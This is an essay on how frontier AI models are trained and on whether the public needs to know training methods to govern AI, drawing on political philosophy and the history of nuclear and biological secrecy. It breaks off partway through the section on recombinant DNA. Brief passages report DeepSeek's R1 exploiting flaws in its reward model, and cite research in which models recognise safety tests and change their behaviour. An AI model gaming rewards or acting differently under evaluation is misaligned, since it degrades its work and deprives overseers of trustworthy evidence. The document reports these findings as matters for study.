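# Open research, public disclosure and democratic control of AI training methods

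## How AI models are trained and who knows how

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text, computer code or actions one small piece at a time. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. A developer runs a training process on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, and the process adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model does well at whatever the developer has chosen to measure. The training method consists of the data, the objectives, the algorithms, the order of the stages and the amount of computing. It determines much of what a model knows, can do and will refuse to do.

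The companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers) revise their training methods from month to month. They publish little about them, and less than they used to, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). California and the European Union have passed laws that require some developers to disclose more. People disagree about how much such laws can achieve, and about the older idea behind them, that the public can better control a technology if it can see how it works. To judge either question, a reader needs a rough idea of what developers could disclose.

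### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six models built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole sequence in unusually full detail. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The largest K2-Horizon model read 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Pretraining uses most of the computing, and mistakes can waste a lot of it, so the team made its main choices beforehand through small experiments: how strongly each batch of text should change the weights, and how much of each kind of text to include.

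A good part of that text was synthetic, meaning written by other models. The K2 Team's software produced about 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining. Developers who use synthetic data must also decide which model writes it, what it writes about and which results to throw away. After pretraining, the team ran a shorter "mid-training" stage on 1.9 trillion tokens selected more carefully, with longer documents and records of models carrying out tasks.

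Post-training shapes what the pretrained model can and will do. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the mechanics. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the training process then compares that reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

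$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Good training tasks therefore have to be hard for the model but not impossible, which is one reason developers pay for them and guard them. Over 10,400 such steps, DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

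Much depends on who or what assigns the reward. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Mellum2's developers used only tasks that can be checked this way, because a second model trained to judge answers would add noise. No program can check helpfulness or harmlessness, so for these developers do train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for human judgement. DeepSeek trained one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under guidelines fixed in advance. Whoever wrote those guidelines decided a fair amount of what DeepSeek's R1 model refuses to do. DeepSeek also found that R1 learned to exploit flaws in its helpfulness reward model, scoring higher while getting worse at programming problems, so it used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round.

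Some of these choices matter more than they appear to. DeepSeek trained R1 on examples of reasoning written in the first person because users find that style more engaging, and acknowledged in the same passage that it may lead people to trust the model more than they should. Nobody could have learned that motive just by using the product.

Distillation lets a developer skip much of this process by training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by its own models, to pass some of R1's ability on to six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. Rivals can do the same with any output they can collect, which strongly affects what companies hide.

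### A change of method, seen from outside

From 2018 to 2023, developers improved their models mainly by doing more pretraining. OpenAI scaled it up about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The method then changed, and on 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

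OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), showed that the approach worked. The older model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. Two charts showed accuracy rising as OpenAI used more computing for reinforcement learning and as the model spent longer thinking, but they did not give the amounts of computing. The announcement also left out which tasks the model had practised, how OpenAI scored the attempts and which model OpenAI had started from. OpenAI decided not to show users the raw reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training on it.

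So in the autumn of 2024, an official could know that a company had found a second way to make models more capable without a larger pretraining run, but could only guess how large the new training stage was. Specialists were guessing too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind that the reasoning training behind o1 had probably taken less than 10% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o. It added that public information on the amount was lacking and that o1 might not have been built on GPT-4o.

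In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and described the rewards, the stages and many of the settings used to train it. This showed outsiders one way to produce such reasoning, but not how OpenAI had done it. The January paper left out the cost and the hardware, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* noted, and DeepSeek disclosed both only in the peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* that September. Training R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

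Those numbers allow a rough check on outside estimates. Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about one-fifth as much computing as pretraining its base model. DeepSeek's figures, $202,000 against some $6 million, put it at about one-thirtieth. Epoch AI counted operations and DeepSeek reported rental costs, but that difference is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. The estimate seems to have been well off even though outsiders knew far more about R1-Zero than about o1.

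Epoch AI wrote that pretraining had made up 90–99% of training computing when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but that computing for reasoning training had since been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Such growth cannot last long, but a year of it is enough to outdate a rule that assumes pretraining dominates. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that Scale AI, a contractor that helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026. However, pretraining still took most of the computing for the K2-Horizon models of November 2026.

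Outsiders could measure models' progress more easily than they could explain it. Epoch AI later found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. But developers had made several changes within the same few months, so outsiders could not tell from test scores alone how much reinforcement learning had contributed.

### Who knows the recipe

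A developer's own research staff know best how its models are trained, and they know more than any paper would include. At the three companies that Epoch AI examined, including OpenAI, final training runs took only a small share of the spending on research computing. Much of the rest goes to experiments. Knowing which ones failed can save a competitor months, but that knowledge rarely leaves the company.

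Contractors know parts of how AI models are trained. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Developers also pay doctors and scientists to write questions and example answers. A firm that supplies several developers may know more about where the field is heading than any government ministry. The public often learns of a change in training methods from an interview. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, for example, Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked".

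Outside evaluators occasionally get access to an AI company's internal information. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

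Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was examining. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but they would justify the same deletions, so outsiders can't tell which one motivated a given redaction.

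Companies say less about a third reason, legal exposure. A list of training data can identify people who might sue over its use. Describing distillation can amount to admitting copying, and DeepSeek used documents released with its *Nature* paper to deny that R1 had learned by copying rivals' outputs. Unlike the other two reasons, legal exposure comes from the law itself, so legislators can change it.

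### Four kinds of openness, and open weights

People use "openness" to mean at least four different arrangements, and arguments about AI often go wrong because the speakers mean different ones. One fact that helps to distinguish these arrangements is the share of computing that a developer uses for reinforcement learning.

Open publication means releasing a method or result in enough detail for others to understand and reproduce it. The K2 Team released its training data, code, logs, and 380 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the models at successive points in training. Readers can learn that reinforcement learning took 4.7 of the 13.3 days of post-training for the largest model, and they can recompute that figure from the logs. Competitors can also copy the training method.

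Publication on this scale also lets outsiders test what a stage of training does. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether post-training makes models invent more references, which requires versions of the same model from before and after each stage. The main tests had to use openly released models, because companies that sell access to closed models don't offer the earlier versions.

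With public disclosure, a developer tells everyone a fact about its work without making the work reproducible. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said it had spent more computing on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. Citizens and rivals learn which amount was larger, but they can't check the claim or rebuild Composer from it. Still, a legislator deciding whether a rule should continue to count only pretraining computing needs little more than this.

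Under confidential reporting, the developer gives the information to a public authority, which does not publish it. Its officials learn the exact share and can compare it with other companies' figures, which no single developer can do. Voters learn only what the authority does with the number, so they have to trust that it asked the right question and understood the answer.

Access lets outside evaluators examine the evidence themselves. METR saw Anthropic's measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning and how much training compute went to each, so it could look directly at the kind of split that Epoch AI had been trying to infer for o1 from the outside. METR concluded in its public report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the report left out most of the figures behind that conclusion. Even so, access can expose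 gaps in public disclosure. METR read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

Releasing a model's weights is different from disclosing how it was trained. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, study it and train it further, and the company cannot take it back. But nobody can tell from the weights what data went into training, which answers earned rewards or how much computing each stage used. R1 was free to download from January 2025, but its training cost stayed unknown until September. Stanford HAI makes the same distinction, calling a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices. Companies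 that release weights disclose more on average, but three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, were rated quite opaque. A law that rewards "open" models without defining the term may lead companies to release weights without disclosing how they trained the models.

For most frontier models, some employees know what share of computing goes to reinforcement learning, and an evaluator or an official may know, but voters do not. That share may also change before a legislature finishes debating it. This raises the questions of whether law can keep pace with private training methods that change this quickly, and whether developers publishing them would help the public govern the technology or mainly help more people build it.

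## Whether democratic control requires open knowledge

### Power that the public can watch

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer who died in 1832, expected officials to serve themselves unless other people were watching. In *On Publicity*, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and argued that no regular government should run on it. He gave the job of watching to what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. According to Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, this was a tribunal only in name, made up of anyone in the world who took an interest in what officials did, and its only immediate weapon was publicity. Bentham therefore wanted both a free press and a legal duty on officials to produce the information that people would need to judge them. He allowed an exception for national security, with independent scrutiny to stop officials from abusing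 it.

Applied to AI companies, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who hold great power over others should have to answer to them.
2. Nobody can hold a person to account for conduct they cannot see.
3. Frontier developers hold such power, and they exercise some of it when they choose a training method.
4. So the public should be able to see how frontier developers train their models.

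The first premise is easier to accept for governments than for companies, because voters cannot dismiss a chief executive as Bentham's electors could dismiss the officials they were watching. Publicity about a company works only through others, such as its customers, staff, a court or a legislature. The third premise is true of some training choices, such as DeepSeek's safety guidelines, but not of ordinary engineering choices, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the weights.

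The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. Citizens may need to know what a company does, and on what principle, without needing the full details of its training methods. Immanuel Kant offered a way to make this distinction in a 1795 essay on peace between states. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. One of his examples was a state that makes treaties while intending to drop them whenever its survival seems to require it. If the state announced this principle, nobody would sign a treaty with it.

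Kant's test applies to principles rather than to every detail. A company can announce that it keeps its reward programs secret from competitors without making the secrecy less effective, but it could not announce a policy of understating its risks in public without defeating it. The test therefore supports public rules about what developers train for and what they withhold, and allows them to keep training recipes secret under those rules. Kant also noted that passing the test does not show that a principle is just, since someone with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. Candour from a dominant company thus proves little about whether its conduct is fair.

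Politicians still make the accountability argument. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the US Congress, replied on 12 September that this fell far short. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports his complaint that AI leaders act like a priesthood speaking Latin and keep everyone else uninformed, even though the subject behind the jargon is fairly simple. Bentham made much the same complaint about the lawyers, clergymen and doctors of his day. He thought their specialist language and slow, expensive procedures excluded outsiders and protected their privileges.

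Khanna asked for one piece of information, Amodei's personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which people in the field call "P(doom)". His other demands were for a ban on AI that improves itself, and for liability and criminal penalties for those who create AI that does illegal things. Congress could pass both without learning how anyone trains a model, but to enforce the ban, an inspector would have to recognise self-improvement inside a company's research programme. Senator Chris Van Hollen's demand on the same day required even less inside knowledge. He wanted OpenAI to withdraw its model GPT-6 Astra from public use unless the company could guarantee safety, and he relied on security incidents that OpenAI had itself reported.

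Van Hollen was reacting to consequences, which the American philosopher John Dewey thought a public most needs to know about. Dewey was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had argued in the 1920s that ordinary citizens could never know enough to direct public affairs. In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) accepted much of that diagnosis but rejected rule by experts. He proposed that experts investigate and publish their findings, while everyone else judges what the findings mean for their common life. Experts also need to hear from the public, because only the wearer knows where a shoe pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

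On Dewey's view, the public has a claim to know every consequence that concerns it. This would include much more than AI companies now disclose, but not the detail needed to reproduce their training methods. The weakness of this view is that only people who know the method can see some consequences early. In the autumn of 2024, for instance, an official who looked only at o1's effects on its users could not have seen that rules based on pretraining compute might soon go out of date.

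### Mistakes that outsiders find

Another argument for openness concerns truth rather than power. In a 1942 essay on the norms of science, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific findings belong to the community whose earlier work made them possible, so a scientist who keeps them secret breaks a rule. He mentioned Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist whom scientists admire for his talent. Cavendish left important discoveries unpublished, so other scientists could not use or correct them. Merton paired this norm with organised scepticism, the habit of withholding belief until others have examined the evidence.

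In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers whose results happened to agree with those of real scientists. Popper denied that Crusoe was doing science in the full sense, because nobody else could check his work. On his account, objectivity comes from many people with different blind spots criticising one another, not from the fair-mindedness of any one scientist.

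The argument assumes only that every research group makes mistakes it cannot see, and that outsiders will find some of them if they have enough detail. Evidence from AI research supports the second assumption. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing behind R1-Zero looked reasonable until DeepSeek published costs that put the figure about six times lower. The study of invented references also depended on openly released models.

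But neither premise is about voters. The argument would also hold in a country without elections, and Merton was describing a community of scientists. Nor does the argument always require open publication. METR needed only confidential access to find that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration of its research. Anthropic had invited METR, though. An invited critic is better than none, but Popper's account depends on critics whom nobody picked.

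Cost limits this kind of checking too. An outsider with the K2 Team's logs would still have to pay for another training run to find out whether a different recipe would have produced a safer model. Critics of a method also tend to ask whether it achieves its aim, and may never ask the political question of whether anyone should pursue that aim.

### Who decides what to work on

In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher called research "well-ordered" when it pursues the questions that people with different points of view would choose together, after learning what the science makes possible and listening seriously to one another's needs. He did not want to put research priorities to an uninformed vote. Among other things, he suggested taking small groups of citizens behind the scenes, where researchers would teach them enough to make informed judgments and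 report back to others. Khanna has a similar aim but puts more emphasis on money. He writes in The Nation's *AI for the People* that democracy, not the wealth of the industry's owners, should define what counts as progress in AI.

Kitcher's argument supports an unusual kind of openness, about research plans and budgets. Companies choose what to work on before they have any results, so a paper that describes a finished training method comes too late for citizens to influence the choice. Citizens would need to know, for example, how much a company means to spend on automating its own research compared with studying how its models can fail. Even the fullest technical report rarely covers this. Voters have an obvious claim to direct research that their taxes pay for, but their claim to direct research that a company funds itself has to rest on what the research may do to other people. For frontier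 AI, this seems a strong enough basis for giving voters a say, though perhaps not for letting them set the whole agenda.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, would have resisted even that. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he compared scientists to people working on an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If each works alone on a private set of pieces, they get almost nowhere. If a central authority directs everyone, they can go only as fast as the authority can think. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible and decide for themselves what to try next. No one has to understand the whole puzzle. Each scientist can judge the work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements keep standards roughly equal across science.

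Like Merton, Polanyi thought science needed open publication, but he wanted openness so that scientists could govern themselves. He thought attempts to steer research towards public purposes could stop or damage it but not usefully shape it. Two people can therefore both demand "open AI research" and want opposite things. If voters agreed with Khanna and banned self-improving AI, an open literature on the subject would make the ban harder to enforce, because more people in more places would know the next step in building it.

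Polanyi recalled appearing on a BBC programme with Bertrand Russell in January 1945, when a questioner asked what practical use anyone might make of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded. This part of Polanyi's case is hard to rebut, because if he and Russell couldn't foresee where physics was going, a panel of citizens will struggle to do so for AI. But the story doesn't help him much, because voters might have wanted a say in the kind of use that both men missed.

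His essay is also a poor defence of how frontier companies work now. They hide their findings from one another, so scientists cannot coordinate in the way he described, and the public doesn't choose the direction of research either.

### Choices that publication removes

Another drawback of open publication for democracy is that it cannot be undone. A legislature can order the release of a secret method, but it cannot make a published one secret again. If voters should be free to change course as they learn more, then a researcher who publishes a powerful method today prevents them from deciding next year to keep it secret. Physicists and biologists have faced this problem too, and in AI there is the added worry that publishing a method may help rivals advance faster.

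This argument is sound but incomplete, because secrecy can remove choices too. A company may train a model in private and release it to hundreds of millions of people, and by the time legislators understand what is new about it, offices and schools depend on it. Withdrawing the model is then still legally possible but politically very difficult.

Withholding a method may also preserve the choice only briefly. DeepSeek published a way to produce o1's kind of reasoning about four months after OpenAI withheld its own method. American voters had no chance to use any delay from OpenAI's secrecy, since hardly any of them knew there was something to decide. Delay helps democratic control if someone who answers to the public learns of the method in the meantime and has the authority to act.

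The irreversibility argument is also much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. It applies fully to weights and detailed recipes, which people can use to build things. It hardly applies to the cost of a training run, or to the fact that a company rewarded its model for holding users' attention, because readers can do little with such facts except form an opinion about the company.

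### Why seeing is not yet governing

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether disclosure restores trust, as its supporters often expect. She argued that transparency removes secrecy, but that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and a duty to publish does not make anyone honest. It may even make people less honest, since those who know that everything they write will become public tend to write more guardedly. In her view, people can place trust sensibly when they have a chance to check what others tell them.

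Anthropic's August 2026 risk report fits O'Neill's point, since people who read only the public version could not have noticed the understatement themselves. Bentham was more hopeful about trust and counted public confidence among the benefits of publicity, but he wanted citizens to be wary of officials in general and to trust only those who had proved worthy of it. As O'Neill argues, publicity can help citizens tell which officials deserve trust only if what officials publish is true.

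Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), an article on holding algorithms to account. Several concern the audience. Disclosure achieves little when the people who see a fact have no power to act on it, and it leaves individuals to inform themselves and choose well. It does not necessarily build trust, and professionals may still control who counts as qualified to interpret the material.

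Ananny and Crawford identify other limits of disclosure. An organisation can hide an awkward fact in a mass of documents. Disclosure can hurt people, for instance by exposing their private data. Readers may mistake looking at a system for understanding it, and even the people who built some systems cannot explain them. A description also becomes outdated when the system changes. Finally, Ananny and Crawford object to treating total secrecy and total openness as the only options.

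The staleness problem is especially severe for training methods that developers revise every month. Looking without understanding is a problem even in the best cases. The K2 Team's 380 checkpoints are very useful to researchers but mean almost nothing to voters unless a researcher turns them into a finding voters can use. However, none of the ten limits shows that secrecy would work better, and most are reasons to go beyond disclosure.

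### The action cycle of disclosure

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil worked out what has to happen after disclosure in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They studied laws that make organisations publish specific facts in order to reduce a specific problem, such as car accidents or pollution. Such a law works, they found, through a chain of responses that they called the action cycle:

1. People receive the information and understand it.
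2. They use it in a decision and choose differently because of it.
3. The organisation that disclosed the information notices the change in their choices and understands the reason.
4. The organisation answers by improving what it does.

If any link fails, the disclosure changes nothing. The links hold best when people get the information as they are deciding, in a form they can use without extra effort, and when organisations already track the choices it affects.

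Restaurant hygiene grades are a common example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began posting inspection results in restaurant windows as letter grades, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Diners can understand a C without knowing any microbiology, and they see it at the door, when they can still choose another restaurant nearby. If customers stay away, the owner notices and can guess why. The inspector's report lists what to fix, and the owner can fix most of it, such as the temperature of a refrigerator.

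The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen, that customers had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about a fifth. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2019 and found no sign that the grades had reduced illness. A salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before the grades were introduced, and its end accounted for the apparent improvement. If Ho and colleagues are right, restaurants improved their published scores while diners got sick about as often as before, so every step in the cycle can work without improving the outcome that matters to diners.

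DeepSeek has publicly acknowledged that it chose R1's first-person style to engage users, who may trust the model too much as a result. Few facts about AI training are more relevant to ordinary users.

The first link is weak because DeepSeek disclosed the fact in a technical paper that few users will read. A journalist could fix this by reporting it in one plain sentence. The cycle breaks at the second link. A user who learns the fact has nothing to compare it with, because other developers don't publish how they chose their models' manner of speaking. A user who leaves DeepSeek could end up with a company that does the same thing without disclosing it. Many people also use whatever model their employer has bought, and some will prefer the engaging style.

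The later links in the chain depend on the second. If a few users did leave, DeepSeek would see lower traffic and could easily blame the price or a competitor's new model. It could respond by rewriting its training examples, but the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded would keep the old style. A C grade is useful to diners in Los Angeles because they can compare it with the grades of nearby restaurants. If only one developer makes a disclosure, users have nothing to compare it with, and the developer may even suffer for its honesty.

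The comparison with restaurants fails in another way for the most serious risks. Diners who may fall ill chose the restaurant themselves, but someone whose hospital suffers a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model, and so cannot stop buying it. For such risks, legislators, regulators, judges or perhaps insurers have to use the information, and they have to act on it through a rule or a ruling.

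Some training facts that are useless to a shopper are useful in this second kind of cycle. Cursor's statement that reinforcement learning had outweighed pretraining will not help anyone choose a coding tool, but it could persuade a legislative committee that a threshold based on pretraining alone would miss more than half of the work. The third and fourth links are then stronger than in the market, because a company will almost certainly notice a law and has to respond to it. The main weakness is that a legislature may take years to react to a fact that was true for one season, whereas a diner reacts to a grade in seconds.

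### Systems that their makers do not fully understand

In the cases discussed so far, somebody already has the knowledge that others lack. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure remedies only this kind of ignorance. He compared six ways of governing AI or similar technologies, including American courts' use of sentencing software and the voluntary safety commitments of frontier companies. The courts' software, COMPAS, is a fairly simple statistical model that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and it predicts little better than untrained volunteers. Outsiders cannot examine it because its maker treats it as a trade secret. If a court or legislature forced the maker to disclose it, any competent statistician could assess it.

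Frontier models are different, in Rost's view, because they can respond to being examined. He cites research in which models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and notes that they change their behaviour when they do. An evaluator with the weights and the complete training logs might still be unable to predict how such a model will act in ordinary use. Rost also argues that more disclosure does not help much when a company writes its own safety standards, runs its own tests and interprets the results, because nobody outside the company has the authority to act on what it discloses.

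In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that the difficulty lies in the models themselves. Even people with full access to a model's weights, including its developers, may be unable to trace why it produced a particular output. The usual tools for explaining outputs work after the fact, and different tools can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Tran gives the example of an image classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of the snow in the background, which shows how far the basis for a model's output can be from human reasoning. Researchers did discover the role of the snow, so the problem is not hopeless, but a language model with hundreds of billions of weights has many more places where such a shortcut could go unnoticed.

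A developer could therefore publish its entire training method and still leave the public unable to predict how the model will behave. The method is still useful as evidence. An evaluator who knows that a model practised on tasks resembling a safety test can judge how much weight to give its score, even without understanding the model's internal workings. Merton's argument also applies here, since more people should probably be studying models that their own developers can't explain. Rost offers his larger pattern as a hypothesis, and how far it holds is uncertain. He rated all six cases alone, and he acknowledges that the most capable systems in his sample also had the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell which of the two caused the poor results.

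The main reply comes from medicine. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not discover how it works until 1971. Tran points out that drug regulators never required full knowledge of causes. Instead, they built a system of clinical trials, phased approval, disclosure duties, monitoring after sale and compensation for people who suffer harm. Rost's own ratings give this reply some support. He rated the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, as strong on both accountability and the power to correct mistakes. He also observes that a regulator can order a company to switch a system off without understanding how it works.

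Democratic control of AI therefore doesn't have to wait until somebody can explain the models. But Rost's objection is strongest where the comparison with medicines is weakest, because a drug can't recognise a clinical trial and act differently during it. If a model can recognise a test and behave better, good results before release are weaker evidence than they would be for a drug, and regulators have to rely more on monitoring afterwards. The power to switch a model off also depends on the switch working. Congressman Ted Lieu raised this in his reply to Amodei, which The Tribune reported alongside Khanna's. He welcomed access for outside evaluators but thought it would have limited effect if Anthropic could not control its models, and he asked Amodei to certify that the company could turn them off, now and in the future.

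Citizens are owed more than the power to stop a system. Rost distinguishes this power from legitimacy, which he says requires public reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. If a court sentences someone partly on a program's advice, that person can fairly ask why the program rated them as dangerous, and telling them that the authorities could switch it off doesn't answer the question.

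Companies sometimes cite medicines as proof that society can live with opaque technology, and they are right that it can. But a drug company must give the regulator its trial results to get approval. The regulator can accept not knowing how a drug works because it can demand evidence of the drug's effects, though much of that evidence is never made public. Tran warns that such procedures reproduce opacity as well as manage it, because whoever designs them decides who must reveal what, to whom and with what proof. If the companies make those decisions themselves, visible procedures do not give the public control.

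## How earlier disputes over publishing dangerous research were settled

Nuclear physicists, biologists and cryptographers had to decide whether to publish dangerous knowledge long before AI developers faced the same choice. Their disputes ended very differently, partly because the kinds of knowledge differed and partly because different people made the decisions.

### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, started worrying in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. It was years before anyone knew how to produce one. In January 1939 he learned in New York that scientists in Europe had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, both men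 thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, and Szilard and a few friends proposed that journals delay printing physicists' papers. Physicists would still submit their papers, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority of his group. Leading British physicists and a rival American team in Washington promised support.

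Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had thought up. They also needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power, and a mistaken American news release had led them to think the main facts were already public. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each split atom released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

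Szilard had more success in 1940. The US government declined to help, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. German physicists overestimated carbon's absorption and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though historians disagree about how much the mistake held the Germans back.

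That June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection to weapons. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send his committee every paper on fission before printing it. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. It could do this because a few editors handled nearly all important American physics papers, and because few physicists still wanted to argue as France was collapsing. The public had no say. The secrecy was also imperfect, since Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

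Congress replaced these private arrangements with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act set up a civilian commission, a congressional committee to oversee it, and a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making nuclear weapons and the material for them. Such information is "born secret", as lawyers put it. Unless the government releases it, it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. Elected legislators had at least chosen the rule, but voters could hardly judge how the commission applied it.

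In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the press would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that could contribute to nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

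In September, while *The Progressive*'s appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur who had worked out much of the same design. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" was constitutional. A determined amateur could work out the design, but the factories that make bomb material are much harder to copy.

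### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms held back experiments rather than papers. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and a small committee published a request, with their reasons, that scientists everywhere put off two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself.

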